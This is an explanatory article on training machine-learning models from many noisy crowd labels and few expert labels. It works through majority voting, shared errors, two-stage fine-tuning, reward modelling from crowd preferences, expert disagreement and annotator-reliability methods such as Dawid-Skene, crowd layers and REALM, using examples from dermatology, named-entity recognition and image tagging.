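# Training AI on many noisy crowd labels and few expert labels

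## Crowd labels, expert labels and two ways of training on them

A label is a judgement that someone attaches to an example, such as "spam" for an email or "malignant" for a photograph of a mole. Training adjusts a machine-learning model until its outputs match the labels, in the hope that it will also label unlabelled examples correctly. Developers can use two-stage training when they have many rough labels but few good ones. They first train the model on a large set of cheap labels from non-experts, then continue training it on a small set from experts.

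Developers collect many crowd labels and few expert labels because of cost. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) reports that ImageNet, the image collection behind much of the progress in computer vision, contains about 14 million annotations from about 25,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. For most tasks, no developer could find or pay that many specialists.

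In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) asked professional dermatologists whether the skin lesions in 80 photographs were benign or malignant. Suppose a developer has 100,000 such photographs and wants a model that answers the same question. Paid workers with a page of instructions could label all of them, but the budget might cover dermatologists' judgements on only 500. A worker's judgement is a crowd label, as is a vote by an ordinary forum user, and a dermatologist's judgement is an expert label. The target is the judgement that the finished model should reproduce, here the conclusion of a careful dermatologist. Fine-tuning means continuing to train an already trained model on a smaller, more specific dataset, here the 500 expert labels. To measure how well the model works, the developer sets some photographs aside as a held-out test.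 The model never trains on them, so it cannot score well by memorising the answers.

### Random error and shared error

Some wrong labels come from misclicks or fatigue. These random errors are independent between labellers, so the developer can reduce them by pooling several labels. If three independent workers are each right 70% of the time, all three are right on 34.3% of the photographs and exactly two are right on 44.1%, so the majority is right on 78.4%. The Marquis de Condorcet published the general result in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains, when voters err independently and each is right more often than wrong, the majority's accuracy rises towards 100% as the group grows.

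A shared error is a mistake that most labellers make in the same direction. For instance, some melanomas have no dark pigment, and people who have learned to look for dark, ragged moles tend to label these melanomas harmless. Suppose four fifths of the photographs are easy and each worker labels 80% of them correctly, while the remaining fifth are misleading and each worker labels only 30% of them correctly. The average worker is still right 70% of the time. A majority vote of three workers is right on 89.6% of the easy photographs and 21.6% of the misleading ones, or 76% overall. Adding more workers lowers accuracy on the misleading photographs, because a larger group is more likely to choose the wrong answer by majority.

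| Workers who vote | Majority right: 70% on every photograph | Majority right: 80% on four fifths, 30% on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 76.0% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 78.6% |
| 13 | 93.8% | 80.7% |
| 25 | 98.3% | 80.3% |
| No limit | 100% | 80.0% |

With shared error, accuracy peaks at 13 workers, a little above 80%, and then falls back towards 80%. A group of 13 still gets a few of the misleading photographs right by luck, but a very large crowd gets almost none. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that as the group grows, the majority's error rate tends to the share of cases in which shared circumstances make voters more likely to be wrong than right. Here that share is one fifth. The paper also shows that if γ is the correlation between voters, the vote of *n* people is only as steady as the vote of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)γ) independent people, which never exceeds 1/γ. In the skin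 example the correlation is about 0.19, so a crowd of any size is worth at most about five independent workers.

Keeping the workers apart does not solve this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people who never influence one another can still make the same mistakes because they have seen the same evidence or learned the same concepts. In an example from Prelec and colleagues, most people say that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (the capital is Harrisburg), probably because they know Philadelphia as a large historic city. Giving more weight to confident answers did not help, since the people who were wrong were about as confident as those who were right.

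Agreement among workers is also weaker evidence of a correct label when they tend to make the same errors. In the skin example, when three workers all give the same label, it is wrong 15% of the time, compared with 7% if their errors were independent. Developers who replace the crowd with language models have the same problem. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking labels with AI judges, allows for two explanations when the judges agree, a correct label or a shared bias, and uses the balance between them to decide whether to collect more judgements.

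Expert labels are the obvious remedy for the misleading fifth, but perhaps not the only one. Prelec and colleagues also asked their respondents to predict how other people would answer, then chose the answer that was more popular than predicted. Over 490 questions, this made 21.3% fewer errors than a simple majority. The reduction was 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general-knowledge questions answered by Mechanical Turk workers. The method needs a minority who know the answer, so it doesn't help when nobody in the crowd can recognise an unpigmented melanoma.

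Experts can share errors too. In the same research, art professionals guessed the prices of twentieth-century works. For a work worth 100,000 dollars, the average professional had a 30% chance of making the correct call, and the majority of the panel got the direction right only 10% of the time. The case for buying expert labels therefore depends on the experts being right on the items where the crowd shares an error, not on their general skill.

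### Two-stage training, step by step

In the skin example the procedure would go roughly like this.

1. Crowd workers label the large set, usually with one or a few workers per photograph.
2. The developer merges the labels by majority vote, or with a statistical model of each worker's reliability, or leaves them unmerged.
3. The developer trains the model on all of them.
4. Dermatologists label the small set.
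5. The developer fine-tunes the model on the dermatologists' labels.
6. The developer scores the model on held-out photographs with expert labels.

(The term has another use. Ibrahim and colleagues call a system "two-stage" if it merges crowd labels and then trains on the result, with no experts at all.)

The merging in step 2 matters less than one might expect, because training also pools the labels. A model that has to fit thousands of photographs cannot easily reproduce every misclick, so it tends to learn the pattern behind the labels. This helps because paying every worker to label every photograph is too expensive, and many photographs end up with too few labels for a meaningful vote. But the model also learns the errors that workers share, since those are part of the pattern, so a model that perfectly learned the labels of a very large crowd would be right on the easy four fifths of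 the photographs and wrong on the rest.

Of 500 photographs drawn at random for expert labelling, about 100 come from the misleading fifth. Whether 100 are enough depends on what the misleading lesions have in common. If they share a visible feature that the model can already represent, a few dozen corrections may carry over to all of them. If each one misleads for a different reason, the model learns little beyond those 100 exceptions. If fine-tuning raises accuracy on the misleading fifth from almost nothing to 90% without lowering it elsewhere, overall accuracy rises from 80% to 98%.

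The developer will see this gain only if experts label the held-out test set. If the labels come from the large crowd instead, the fine-tuned model will score lower than the first-stage model, even though it is the better model. The first-stage model copies the crowd, so it scores 100%. The fine-tuned model scores 82%, because it agrees with the crowd only on the easy photographs and on the few misleading ones that it still gets wrong.

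Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, argue that many benchmarks treat a model's agreement with pooled human labels as its agreement with the right answer. They prove that the first is a lower bound on the second provided that, on items the humans got wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the right answer as any particular wrong one. A model that has learned the crowd's shared errors violates this condition. If the crowd is right 80% of the time, a model that always agrees with it is also right 80% of the time, so its 100% agreement is not a lower bound on its accuracy.

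### Reward modelling from crowd preferences

Another way to use cheap judgements skips the expert stage and has people compare two answers. Almost anyone can do this, and it is much easier than writing an answer or grading one on a scale. Developers use this method for chat assistants, which have to write a good answer rather than choose from a short list of labels.

1. A chat model writes two answers to the same prompt, say a question about whether a changing mole needs a doctor.
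2. A crowd worker picks the better answer.
3. The developer trains a reward model, which is a model that scores answers, on a large number of such choices. (Some papers call it a preference model.)
4. The developer trains the chat model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, describe the usual construction. The developer takes a language model and replaces its last layer with one that outputs a single number, the score *r*(*x*, *y*) of answer *y* to prompt *x*. The workers never supply such scores, only choices, so the developer needs a rule that connects the two. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It turns the scores of two answers into the probability that a person prefers the first:

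$$P(y_0 \text{ preferred to } y_1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,\,y_0) - r(x,\,y_1))}}$$

The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, and equal scores give 50%. Adding ten to both scores doesn't change the probability, so a reward model's score has no meaning by itself.

The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the worker's actual choice, averaged over all comparisons:

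$$L = -\,\text{average of } \log P(\text{the worker's choice})$$

Suppose the reward model gives one answer a score of 2 and the other a score of 1. The difference is 1, and the formula gives a 73% probability that a worker prefers the first. If the worker prefers the first, the loss on this comparison is 0.31, and training widens the gap between the scores a little. If the worker prefers the second, the loss is 1.31, and training narrows the gap with a push almost three times as strong.

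Random error does limited harm here too, because careless choices in opposite directions tend to offset each other. Error that workers share distorts the scores. If 70% of workers prefer a long, reassuring answer about the mole to a short one that correctly tells the person to see a doctor, the loss over many comparisons is lowest when the reassuring answer scores about 0.85 higher. That difference corresponds to a 70% probability that a worker prefers the reassuring answer. Hiring more workers would make the estimate of the difference more precise but wouldn't correct the shared error.

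The reward model then judges answers in place of the workers. In the method that Wang and colleagues use, group relative policy optimisation, the chat model writes several answers to each prompt and the reward model scores them. Training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely, while a penalty limits how far the chat model drifts from the original. Best-of-N sampling is simpler and needs no further training. The chat model writes N answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. Both methods favour answers that the reward model scores highly, so the assistant will be reassuring if the workers liked reassurance.

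Training a reward model on crowd choices differs from two-stage training mainly in its target. The developer of the skin model wants the dermatologist's conclusion and uses crowd labels as a cheap approximation to it. A developer who trains a reward model on crowd choices and tests it on more crowd choices has made the crowd's preference the target. That may be reasonable for tone or clarity, where it is hard to see who would count as an expert, but it is less reasonable for medical advice.

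Developers can also combine the two approaches by training the reward model in two stages. In preference model pretraining, they first train it on a large public record of preferences, such as forum votes, and then fine-tune it on a smaller set of human comparisons. Wang and colleagues trace this idea to 2021 work by Askell and colleagues. The hope was to improve sample efficiency, or the performance gained from each label, because careful comparisons are expensive.

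### Three sources of disagreement between experts

The discussion so far treats expert labels as the truth, but real experts do not agree well enough to justify that. In *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (2023), Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues had 11 intensive-care consultants from one Glasgow hospital rate the same 60 cases from A (relatively stable) to E (severe cardiovascular instability), using six measurements from their daily work. Agreement on the hospital's own cases was 0.383 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The researchers then trained one model on each consultant's labels and ran all 11 models on 2,600 records from an outside dataset. The average kappa between pairs of models was 0.255.

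Their paper lists four general causes of inconsistent labels: lack of expertise, slips, insufficient information and subjectivity in the task. The first should not apply to people this experienced. What a developer should do depends on which of the other three caused the inconsistency.

A slip is a random error by someone who knows better, such as a dermatologist who accidentally clicks "benign" but would correct the label on a second look. Slips are easy to fix by asking the same expert again, or by asking two more experts and taking the majority label.

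Ambiguous items are a different problem. A blurred photograph may not contain enough information to settle the diagnosis, and the guidelines may not say what to do with a borderline lesion. The same expert may label an item differently on different days without making a mistake either time. More votes will reveal the ambiguity but won't resolve it. A sharper photograph, a clearer rule or a "cannot tell" label would help more.

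Some differences of view remain after all of this. Two experts may look carefully at a good photograph, hear each other's reasons and still disagree, perhaps because one of them thinks a missed cancer is so much worse than a needless biopsy that she recommends a biopsy on weaker evidence. In the Glasgow study, one consultant's model was the least likely to classify patients as ready for discharge, and the models of two others were the most likely. That looks more like a difference in the consultants' thresholds than a series of mistakes, although a model built from 60 cases is only a rough record of anyone's judgement.

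Repeated labels help to tell these apart. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) measured how often people labeling tweets agreed with their own earlier labels and with each other. Low self-agreement suggests slips or ambiguous items, while high self-agreement combined with low agreement between people suggests lasting differences. Agreement between annotators was lower than self-agreement in every dataset but one, and that one contained many poor-quality annotations. Some of the disagreement therefore seems to have been stable, though the comparison does not show whether more discussion would have removed it.

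Adjudication means settling a disagreement by discussion or by asking another expert. It works well when the disagreement comes from a slip, and sometimes when the item is ambiguous. If the experts have a lasting difference of view, adjudication still produces a label, but the label depends on who took part in the discussion or who broke the tie. A target is disputed if qualified experts still disagree about it after careful work.

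Sylolypavan and colleagues found that majority voting among the consultants did not solve the problem either, as it consistently led to models that were worse than the best available. In most cases, they got better results by building the consensus only from consultants whose labels a model could learn to reproduce. This is sensible, but it favours consultants whose reasoning is reflected in the six recorded measurements, and might exclude a consultant who is consistent in a subtler way.

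### What disagreement does to a score

Disagreement also limits how well any model can appear to do. Suppose that two dermatologists are equally good, that their errors are independent, and that they agree on 75% of the photographs. Call the share that each gets right *p*. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.75$$

which gives *p* ≈ 0.854. (The equation has a second solution, 0.146, for experts who are nearly always wrong.) Each dermatologist is right about 85% of the time. Now score a perfect model against the labels of one of them. It agrees with her when she is right and disagrees when she is wrong, so it gets about 85%.

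The same effect makes real improvements look smaller. If the errors of the skin model that went from 80% to 98% with fine-tuning are independent of those of the dermatologist who labelled the test, its measured score would rise from 71% to 84%, a gain of 13 points instead of 18. Using the majority label of three such dermatologists reduces the effect, and a perfect model would then score about 94%.

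This calculation depends heavily on the experts being independent. Xu and colleagues derive a limit that also holds when experts tend to be right on the same items. If two experts are equally accurate, neither can be right more often than the square root of their agreement rate, which here is 86.6%. This is slightly looser than 85.4% because their proof ignores the items on which both experts give the same wrong answer. The limit is only an upper bound, so two dermatologists who share enough errors could agree on 75% of the photographs and each be right on just 70%.

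A model can do better than the agreement rate of 75%, which is often mistaken for a ceiling. The main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* was that agreement between annotators approximates an upper bound on a classifier's performance. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) tested this with simulated annotators in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*. Two annotators followed the same rule with a lot of random noise, and each labelled half of 1,000 training items. A simple model trained on the combined labels was then compared with both annotators on a fresh test set. On the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, the model matched the annotators at 0.67 on average, while they matched each other at 0.58, because the model had learned the rule without the noise. It kept its advantage under a wide range of conditions,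 including some in which the annotators had different thresholds, but could lose it when the researchers hid a variable that the annotators were using.

A model can even score above the 85%. If one dermatologist labels both the training set and the test set, the model can learn her habits, including her mistakes, along with her skill. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) argues that a model can learn to replicate the judgement of one rater or one team, and that this explains why the usual limits from agreement between raters did not hold on TUAB, a collection of brain-wave recordings. Part of such a score comes from imitation, which a held-out test labelled by other dermatologists would reveal.

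All of this arithmetic assumes that each photograph has a right answer. That is safe enough for skin lesions, which are either malignant or not. But Ibrahim and colleagues say an objective truth may not exist in some fields, including sentiment analysis, artistic evaluation and even medical diagnosis. Suppose two critics sort essays into good and bad, each with perfect consistency, but agree on 75% of them because they value different things. The equation still gives each critic an accuracy of 85%, though the essays may have no correct labels. A model that has learned the first critic's taste exactly scores 100% against her labels and 75% against her colleague's, so the accuracy the developer reports depends on which critic's judgement they chose as the target.

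## Finding names in news text: when enough expert labels make the crowd's unnecessary

Named-entity recognition means finding the names in a text and sorting them by type, such as person or place. The type of a name is usually less open to dispute than the quality of an essay. In *Crowdsourcing Learning as Domain Adaptation*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021) used news sentences that both crowd workers and experts had labelled, so they could train models on either kind of label, or on a mixture, and see what each contributed.

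The sentences came from CoNLL-2003, a standard collection of news text in which experts had marked every name as a person, location, organisation or "miscellaneous". Filipe Rodrigues, Francisco Pereira and Bernardete Ribeiro had earlier paid 47 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to label 400 of the articles again. The workers produced 16,878 labelled copies of the 5,985 sentences in these articles, an average of nearly three per sentence and 359 per worker.

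Zhang and colleagues illustrate the task with the sentence "Andrea Ferrigate sprinted to his World Cup win", which three workers and an expert labelled as follows.

| | Andrea Ferrigate | World Cup |
|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | person | organisation |
| Worker 2 | person, but only "Ferrigate" marked | miscellaneous |
| Worker 3 | person | organisation |
| Majority vote | person | organisation |
| Expert | person | miscellaneous |

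The vote corrects the second worker's mistake on "Andrea" but gets "World Cup" wrong, because two of the three workers mislabeled it the same way. They did so partly because they didn't know that this collection counts sports events as miscellaneous, which they could hardly have guessed.

The models were scored on separate sentences with expert labels, so the target is the expert's reading. A name counts as found only if the model marks all of it and gives it the right type. Precision (P) is the share of the model's marked names that are right, and recall (R) is the share of the expert's names that the model found. The F1 score combines them:

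$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

### Where pooling stops helping

Zhang and colleagues gave their models 1%, 5%, 25% or 100% of the expert labels, which is about 60, 300, 1,500 or all 5,985 sentences. One model trained only on these expert labels. Another trained on worker and expert labels pooled together, with every labelled copy of a sentence counted equally. A third used the expert label where there was one and the workers' majority vote everywhere else. The last row of the table shows the researchers' own model, which keeps track of who supplied each label. Scores are F1 out of 100.

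| Training labels | 0% | 1% | 5% | 25% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | – | 72.35 | 79.33 | 83.31 | 89.52 |
| Crowd and expert labels pooled | 74.36 | 74.95 | 75.94 | 78.78 | 84.42 |
| Expert labels, majority vote elsewhere | 75.28 | 74.72 | 75.75 | 82.01 | 89.52 |
| Annotator-aware model | 77.95 | 80.97 | 84.29 | 86.31 | 90.06 |

Adding the crowd's labels to 60 expert-labeled sentences raised the score by 2.6 points. Adding them to 300 lowered it by 3.4 points, and adding them to larger expert sets lowered it by about five. Zhang and colleagues write that pooling the labels won at both 1% (60 sentences) and 5% (300 sentences), but in their tables it won only at 1%. The 5% score for expert labels alone, 79.33, appears in two separate tables, so it is probably not a misprint. The crowd's labels seem to stop helping somewhere between 60 and 300 expert-labeled sentences.

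Precision and recall help explain the reversal. With 60 expert sentences, the expert-only model found 75.4% of the names (recall), but only 69.5% of the names it marked were right (precision). Pooling raised precision to 75.1% and left recall almost unchanged. So the crowd's labels helped the model avoid marking the wrong words, and 60 expert sentences were too few for it to learn this.

Once there were 300 expert-labeled sentences, precision was almost the same with or without the crowd labels, but the expert-only model found 82.1% of the names and the pooled model only 75.7%. This is probably because the workers left many names unmarked, which trains a model to miss similar names. Majority voting makes the problem worse because it drops any name that only one worker in three marked. With no expert labels, the majority-vote model had a precision of 83.6% and a recall of only 68.5%.

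The pooled model also gives the expert's labels very little weight. When 5% of sentences had expert labels, fewer than 2% of its training examples came from the expert. Even when every sentence had one, about three quarters of the examples were copies with crowd workers' labels, many of which contradicted the expert's. Replacing the workers' labels with the expert's removes that conflict, so the majority-vote model came within 1.3 points of the expert-only model when 25% of sentences had expert labels.

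The exact crossover point is only a rough guide. For the three smaller shares, Zhang and colleagues tried to pick the most informative sentences instead of drawing them at random, which may have made a small expert set look more useful than it normally would be. They also mixed the two kinds of label in a single training run. They didn't train a model on crowd labels and then fine-tune it on expert labels, or use the expert labels to correct the crowd's, so the study doesn't show where the crossover would be with two-stage training. Two-stage training would probably do better than plain pooling at 5%, because the crowd's labels could not outnumber the expert's in the final stage.

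### Dawid and Skene's procedure

Plain pooling treats careful and careless workers alike. In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate each person's error rates from conflicting answers to medical questions, without knowing the right answers. Their procedure gives each person a confusion matrix, which records how often that person uses each label for each true type.

Suppose two workers, A and B, sort names into organisations and miscellaneous, and the current estimates of their habits are these.

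| True type | A: "organisation" | A: "miscellaneous" | B: "organisation" | B: "miscellaneous" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | 90% | 10% | 80% | 20% |
| Miscellaneous | 60% | 40% | 20% | 80% |

Worker A tends to call events organisations. Suppose also that half of all names are organisations. Now A labels "World Cup" an organisation and B labels it miscellaneous. A vote would be tied, but the procedure multiplies the share of each type by the chance that each worker would give the label they gave:

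$$\text{organisation: } 0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.09$$

$$\text{miscellaneous: } 0.5 \times 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.24$$

Dividing by the total of 0.33 gives a 73% probability that the name is miscellaneous. A's label is weak evidence here, because A would probably have written "organisation" either way.

The next step updates the matrices. Suppose the workers have labelled ten names. They both wrote "organisation" for five and "miscellaneous" for two, and split over the other three as they did over "World Cup". The same multiplication gives each of the five a 14% chance of being miscellaneous, each of the two a 94% chance and each of the three a 73% chance. These add up to about 4.78 miscellaneous names. A called about 2.90 of them organisations, so the estimate of how often A makes this mistake rises from 60% to 61%. B labelled about 4.06 of them correctly, so the estimate of B's accuracy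 on miscellaneous names rises from 80% to 85%. The procedure also updates the share of each type, then repeats both steps with the new figures until they barely change.

Rodrigues and Pereira (2018), in *Deep Learning from Crowds*, set out a version of the same two steps for neural networks. In Dawid and Skene's simpler case, let *q*ₙ(*c*) be the probability that item *n* has true type *c*, *p*(*c*) the share of items of that type, and π the entry in worker *r*'s matrix for true type *c* and label *l*. Then

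$$q_n(c) \propto p(c) \prod_r \pi^r_{c,\,y_n^r} \qquad\qquad \pi^r_{c,l} = \frac{\sum_n q_n(c)\,[\,y_n^r = l\,]}{\sum_n q_n(c)}$$

where *y* is the label that worker *r* gave to item *n*, and the square bracket equals 1 if that label was *l* and 0 otherwise.

Two workers keep the arithmetic short but are too few in practice. With two types, their labels give the procedure only three independent frequencies to estimate five numbers, so many different matrices fit equally well. A third worker removes most of this ambiguity.

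The procedure also assumes that workers' errors are independent given the true type, so shared errors can mislead it. If most workers label sports events as organisations, the best-fitting model may treat that label as correct, which lowers the estimated reliability of a worker who labelled them correctly.

### The crowd layer

Dawid and Skene's procedure uses only the labels, so it gives the same result for any two names that received the same labels from A and B, even if the sentences around them differ. Rodrigues and Pereira wanted a neural network to learn from the text and the workers' habits together, so they added what they call a crowd layer.

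For each word in a sentence, the network outputs a probability for each possible label. During training, the crowd layer multiplies this output by a separate matrix for each worker to predict that worker's label. Each matrix starts as the identity matrix, so the initial prediction for every worker is the same as the network's output. Training compares each prediction with the worker's actual label and adjusts both the matrix and the network. After training, the developer removes the crowd layer and uses the network's output directly.

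If the matrix for worker A has picked up A's habit with sports events, then A's "organisation" is roughly what the layer predicts for "World Cup". The error is small, and the network itself barely changes. A label of "organisation" from a worker without that habit would cause a larger correction. (Other researchers have modelled the individual doctors who grade eye disease on a similar principle.)

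Rodrigues and Pereira reported that a network trained on majority votes from the 47 workers' labels had an F1 score of 54.6, while the best version with a crowd layer scored 62.4. The same network trained on the true labels scored 72.5, so the crowd layer closed a little under half of the gap between majority votes and true labels. An older statistical model scored 62.6 on this data, but it took several hours to train, while the crowd layer took minutes.

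If the crowd layer's matrices have too many parameters, the network's own output no longer has to represent the true label, because the layer can convert almost any output into the workers' answers. Rodrigues and Pereira ran into this problem when they added more parameters for each worker. They also note that the layer will fail if a vast majority of the workers answer at random or maliciously.

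These scores are now mainly of historical interest. Three years later, Zhang and colleagues scored 75.28 using plain majority votes and a model built on BERT, a language model that Google had trained on a large amount of text. The comparison across papers is rough, but the better starting model seems to have raised the score more than better handling of the workers' labels did.

### Each annotator as a domain

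Zhang and colleagues instead assume that each worker's labels are correct by that worker's own understanding of the task. The problem then resembles domain adaptation, where a developer trains a model on several kinds of text, such as film reviews and medical notes, and wants it to work on another kind. Here each worker is a separate domain, and the expert is the domain in which the model has to perform.

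Their model describes each annotator with a list of eight numbers. A small generator network turns these numbers into settings for adapters, which are trainable modules inserted into BERT while its original parameters stay fixed. The model therefore processes the same sentence slightly differently depending on whose label it has to predict. To label new text, the developer supplies the expert's eight numbers.

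Without expert labels, the model can't learn the expert's numbers, so Zhang and colleagues use the average of the 47 workers' numbers, which gave the 77.95 in the first column of the table. With expert labels, the model learns the expert's numbers the same way it learns a worker's. The crowd's labels still train the parts that all annotators share, but they no longer count as evidence of what the expert would write. This is probably why the crowd's labels kept helping this model after they had begun to hurt the pooled one.

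Keeping track of annotators is not enough. Zhang and colleagues also rebuilt two earlier models that estimate each worker's bias relative to the truth and set the expert's bias to zero. With 5% of the expert labels, the models scored 78.55 and 77.62, both below the 79.33 from expert labels alone.

To test whether workers follow their own rules consistently, the researchers trained on 85% of the crowd's labels and predicted the rest, worker by worker. Their model scored 77.12 against the workers' actual labels, compared with 68.15 for the pooled model. Much of the disagreement was therefore predictable from the worker's identity, which would not be true of random error. But some workers were simply bad. When the researchers removed the ten who agreed least with the expert, the pooled model without expert labels gained 2.4 points. Their own model gained only 0.3, which suggests that it was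 already avoiding most of the harm from those workers' labels.

With expert labels for 300 sentences, the annotator-aware model scored 84.29, slightly more than training on expert labels alone achieved with 1,500. On this data, the crowd's labels therefore replaced roughly 1,200 expert-labeled sentences. Their benefit shrank quickly as expert labels were added. The model's lead over expert-only training was 8.6 points when 1% of sentences had expert labels, 5.0 at 5%, 3.0 at 25% and 0.5 at 100%. A developer who already had expert labels for every sentence could reasonably skip collecting 16,878 crowd labels for so small a gain.

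### REALM: estimating expertise during fine-tuning

Developers now often fine-tune a general language model where they would once have built a network for a single task. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, bring the estimation of annotators' reliability into that setting. Their method learns one number per annotator, the expertise β, alongside the language model, and it uses no expert labels. If a question has *K* possible answers and the model gives answer *y* the probability *P*(*y*), then the probability that annotator *i* chooses *y* is

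$$\beta_i\,P(y) + \frac{1-\beta_i}{K}$$

An annotator with β = 1 answers as the model does, and one with β = 0 guesses. Training adjusts the model and all the β values together to make the observed labels as probable as possible.

The formula automatically reduces the influence of unreliable annotators. Suppose a question has four possible answers and an annotator picks one to which the model gives only a 5% probability. If β is 0.9, the formula gives that choice a probability of 0.07, of which 0.045 comes from the model's term. The label then affects the model 64% as strongly as it would in ordinary training. If β is 0.1, the probability is 0.23, nearly all of it from guessing, and the label has only about 2% of its usual effect.

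Ghiasvand and colleagues tested REALM on four datasets with real human labels: personal attacks (WikiAttack) and toxic comments (WikiToxicity) on Wikipedia, positive and negative sentiment (SentPolarity), and emotions (GoEmotions). The table gives the accuracy of a 250-million-parameter version of Flan-T5, a Google language model, trained on all the labels available for each item.

| Dataset | Ordinary fine-tuning | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | REALM | Correct labels |
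|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiAttack | 84.6 | 84.9 | 91.6 | 93.5 | 96.3 |
| WikiToxicity | 70.8 | 66.6 | 69.9 | 73.1 | 74.4 |
| SentPolarity | 88.2 | 86.7 | 88.6 | 89.3 | 90.8 |
| GoEmotions | 61.3 | 61.6 | 60.6 | 61.5 | 70.2 |

Dawid and Skene's nearly fifty-year-old procedure still recovered most of the gain on WikiAttack. REALM had a clearer advantage when each item had only one label, which left no labels to compare or vote on. In that setting, it beat ordinary fine-tuning by up to 7.7 points. It made almost no difference on GoEmotions, whose trained raters were all about equally good.

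The size of the other gains is partly due to how the researchers chose the workers. They built the training pools from the workers who agreed most and least with the reference labels, and half of the WikiAttack pool agreed with those labels barely more often than they would have by chance. An ordinary crowd has more workers in the middle, who are harder to tell apart.

The largest gains came in tests with simulated annotators. Ghiasvand and colleagues simulated three annotators on five question-answering datasets. In the hardest setting, one was right 90% of the time and the other two 10%. REALM's average lead over ordinary fine-tuning in this setting grew with model size, from 6.7 points at 80 million parameters to 17.3 at 780 million. Its biggest lead was 50 points, on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physics.

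PIQA questions have two possible answers, so guessing would be right half the time. Ordinary fine-tuning scored only 26% because it learned the wrong answers of the two bad annotators. The paper describes these annotators as near-random, but they were wrong on nine questions out of ten, and few real crowds would behave this way.

REALM also represents less about each annotator than the older methods could. It gives each one a single reliability number, so it cannot represent that worker A is reliable about people and unreliable about sports events, and its formula treats every mistake as a guess. REALM usually kept its lead in some simulations where the annotators leaned towards the same wrong answer, but one of those annotators was still right 90% of the time. None of the simulations included items that even the best annotators tended to get wrong together, which is where a developer would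 most want an expert.

The method needs a fixed list of possible answers, so it does not apply to free-form writing. Researchers have also begun to use reliability estimates when training on preferences. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) proposes to estimate each annotator's reliability and the hidden correct choice while training a model on human comparisons. Ghiasvand and colleagues did not test REALM on finding names in news text or combine it with expert labels, so it is still unknown how many expert-labeled sentences would make the crowd unnecessary for a current language model. The number could be well below the few thousand that Zhang and colleagues' results suggest.

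## Tagging photographs and pavements: repairing noisy labels before the final training stage

The annotator-aware model for news text required a record of which worker supplied each label. Many large datasets have no such record, only noisy labels and a small set that someone has checked. Two-stage training fine-tunes on the checked labels at the end. In *Learning From Noisy Large-Scale Datasets With Minimal Supervision*, Veit, Alldrin and colleagues (2017) argue that the checked labels are more useful for repairing the noisy ones.

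Veit and colleagues used Open Images, a public collection of about 9 million photographs with 79 million tags from a vocabulary of 6,012. The tags came from an existing image classifier, so they are not strictly crowd labels. Their mistakes are closer to shared error than to random error, because a single classifier made them all. People had checked the tags on another 167,000 photographs and rejected 26.6% of those tags. Veit and colleagues trained on about 40,000 of these photographs and kept the rest for testing.

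They argue against fine-tuning last on the grounds that 40,000 photographs are too few to teach a network what 6,012 things look like. Each class has only about 85 checked tags on average, and rare classes have far fewer. But the same photographs may be enough to teach a network what mistakes are common in the tags. For example, most sports photographs in the collection are tagged "ball game" and "team sport", including some that show neither. Once a network has learned this from the checked photographs, it can correct the same mistake across all 9 million.

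### A network that corrects tags

The system has three parts. An image network turns each photograph into a list of numbers that describe its visual features. A cleaning network takes these features and all of the photograph's noisy tags, and outputs a correction for each tag. A classifier, which is the part the developer keeps, predicts the tags from the features alone.

If *y* is the list of noisy tags (1 for present, 0 for absent), *f* the visual features and *g* the correction, the cleaned tags are

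$$\hat{c} = \text{clip}\big(y + g(y, f),\ 0,\ 1\big)$$

where "clip" keeps each value between 0 and 1. Suppose a photograph of a lone weightlifter has the tag "team sport" and lacks the tag "muscle". A correction of −0.9 to the first gives a cleaned value of 0.1, and a correction of +0.7 to the second gives 0.7. The cleaning network needs the photograph as well as the tags because the same tag can go wrong in different ways. "Coconut", for example, may refer to a drink, a fruit or a tree.

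Veit and colleagues trained the cleaning network and the classifier together, using nine photographs with noisy tags for every one with checked tags. The cleaning network learned from the checked tags, and the classifier learned from those tags where they existed and from the cleaned tags everywhere else. They did not let the classifier's errors adjust the cleaning network, because the two could then have agreed perfectly by assigning no tags to any photograph.

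For comparison, they fine-tuned the last layer of a network trained only on the noisy tags, using either the checked photographs or a mixture. The scores are average precision out of 100, which measures how consistently a model ranks correct tags above incorrect ones.

| Training | All tags together | Average over classes |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy tags only | 83.82 | 61.82 |
| Then fine-tuned on one checked photograph to nine noisy ones | 84.80 | 61.90 |
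| Then fine-tuned on checked photographs only | 85.88 | 61.53 |
| Cleaning network and classifier together | 87.67 | 62.38 |

Fine-tuning on the checked photographs achieved a little over half of the cleaning network's gain when all tags count equally, but made the model slightly worse when all classes count equally. Common classes improved, but the model overfitted to the few checked examples of the rarer ones. The cleaning network helped most with classes in which 20% to 80% of the tags were wrong. If nearly every tag in a class was wrong, the network had almost no correct examples to learn from.

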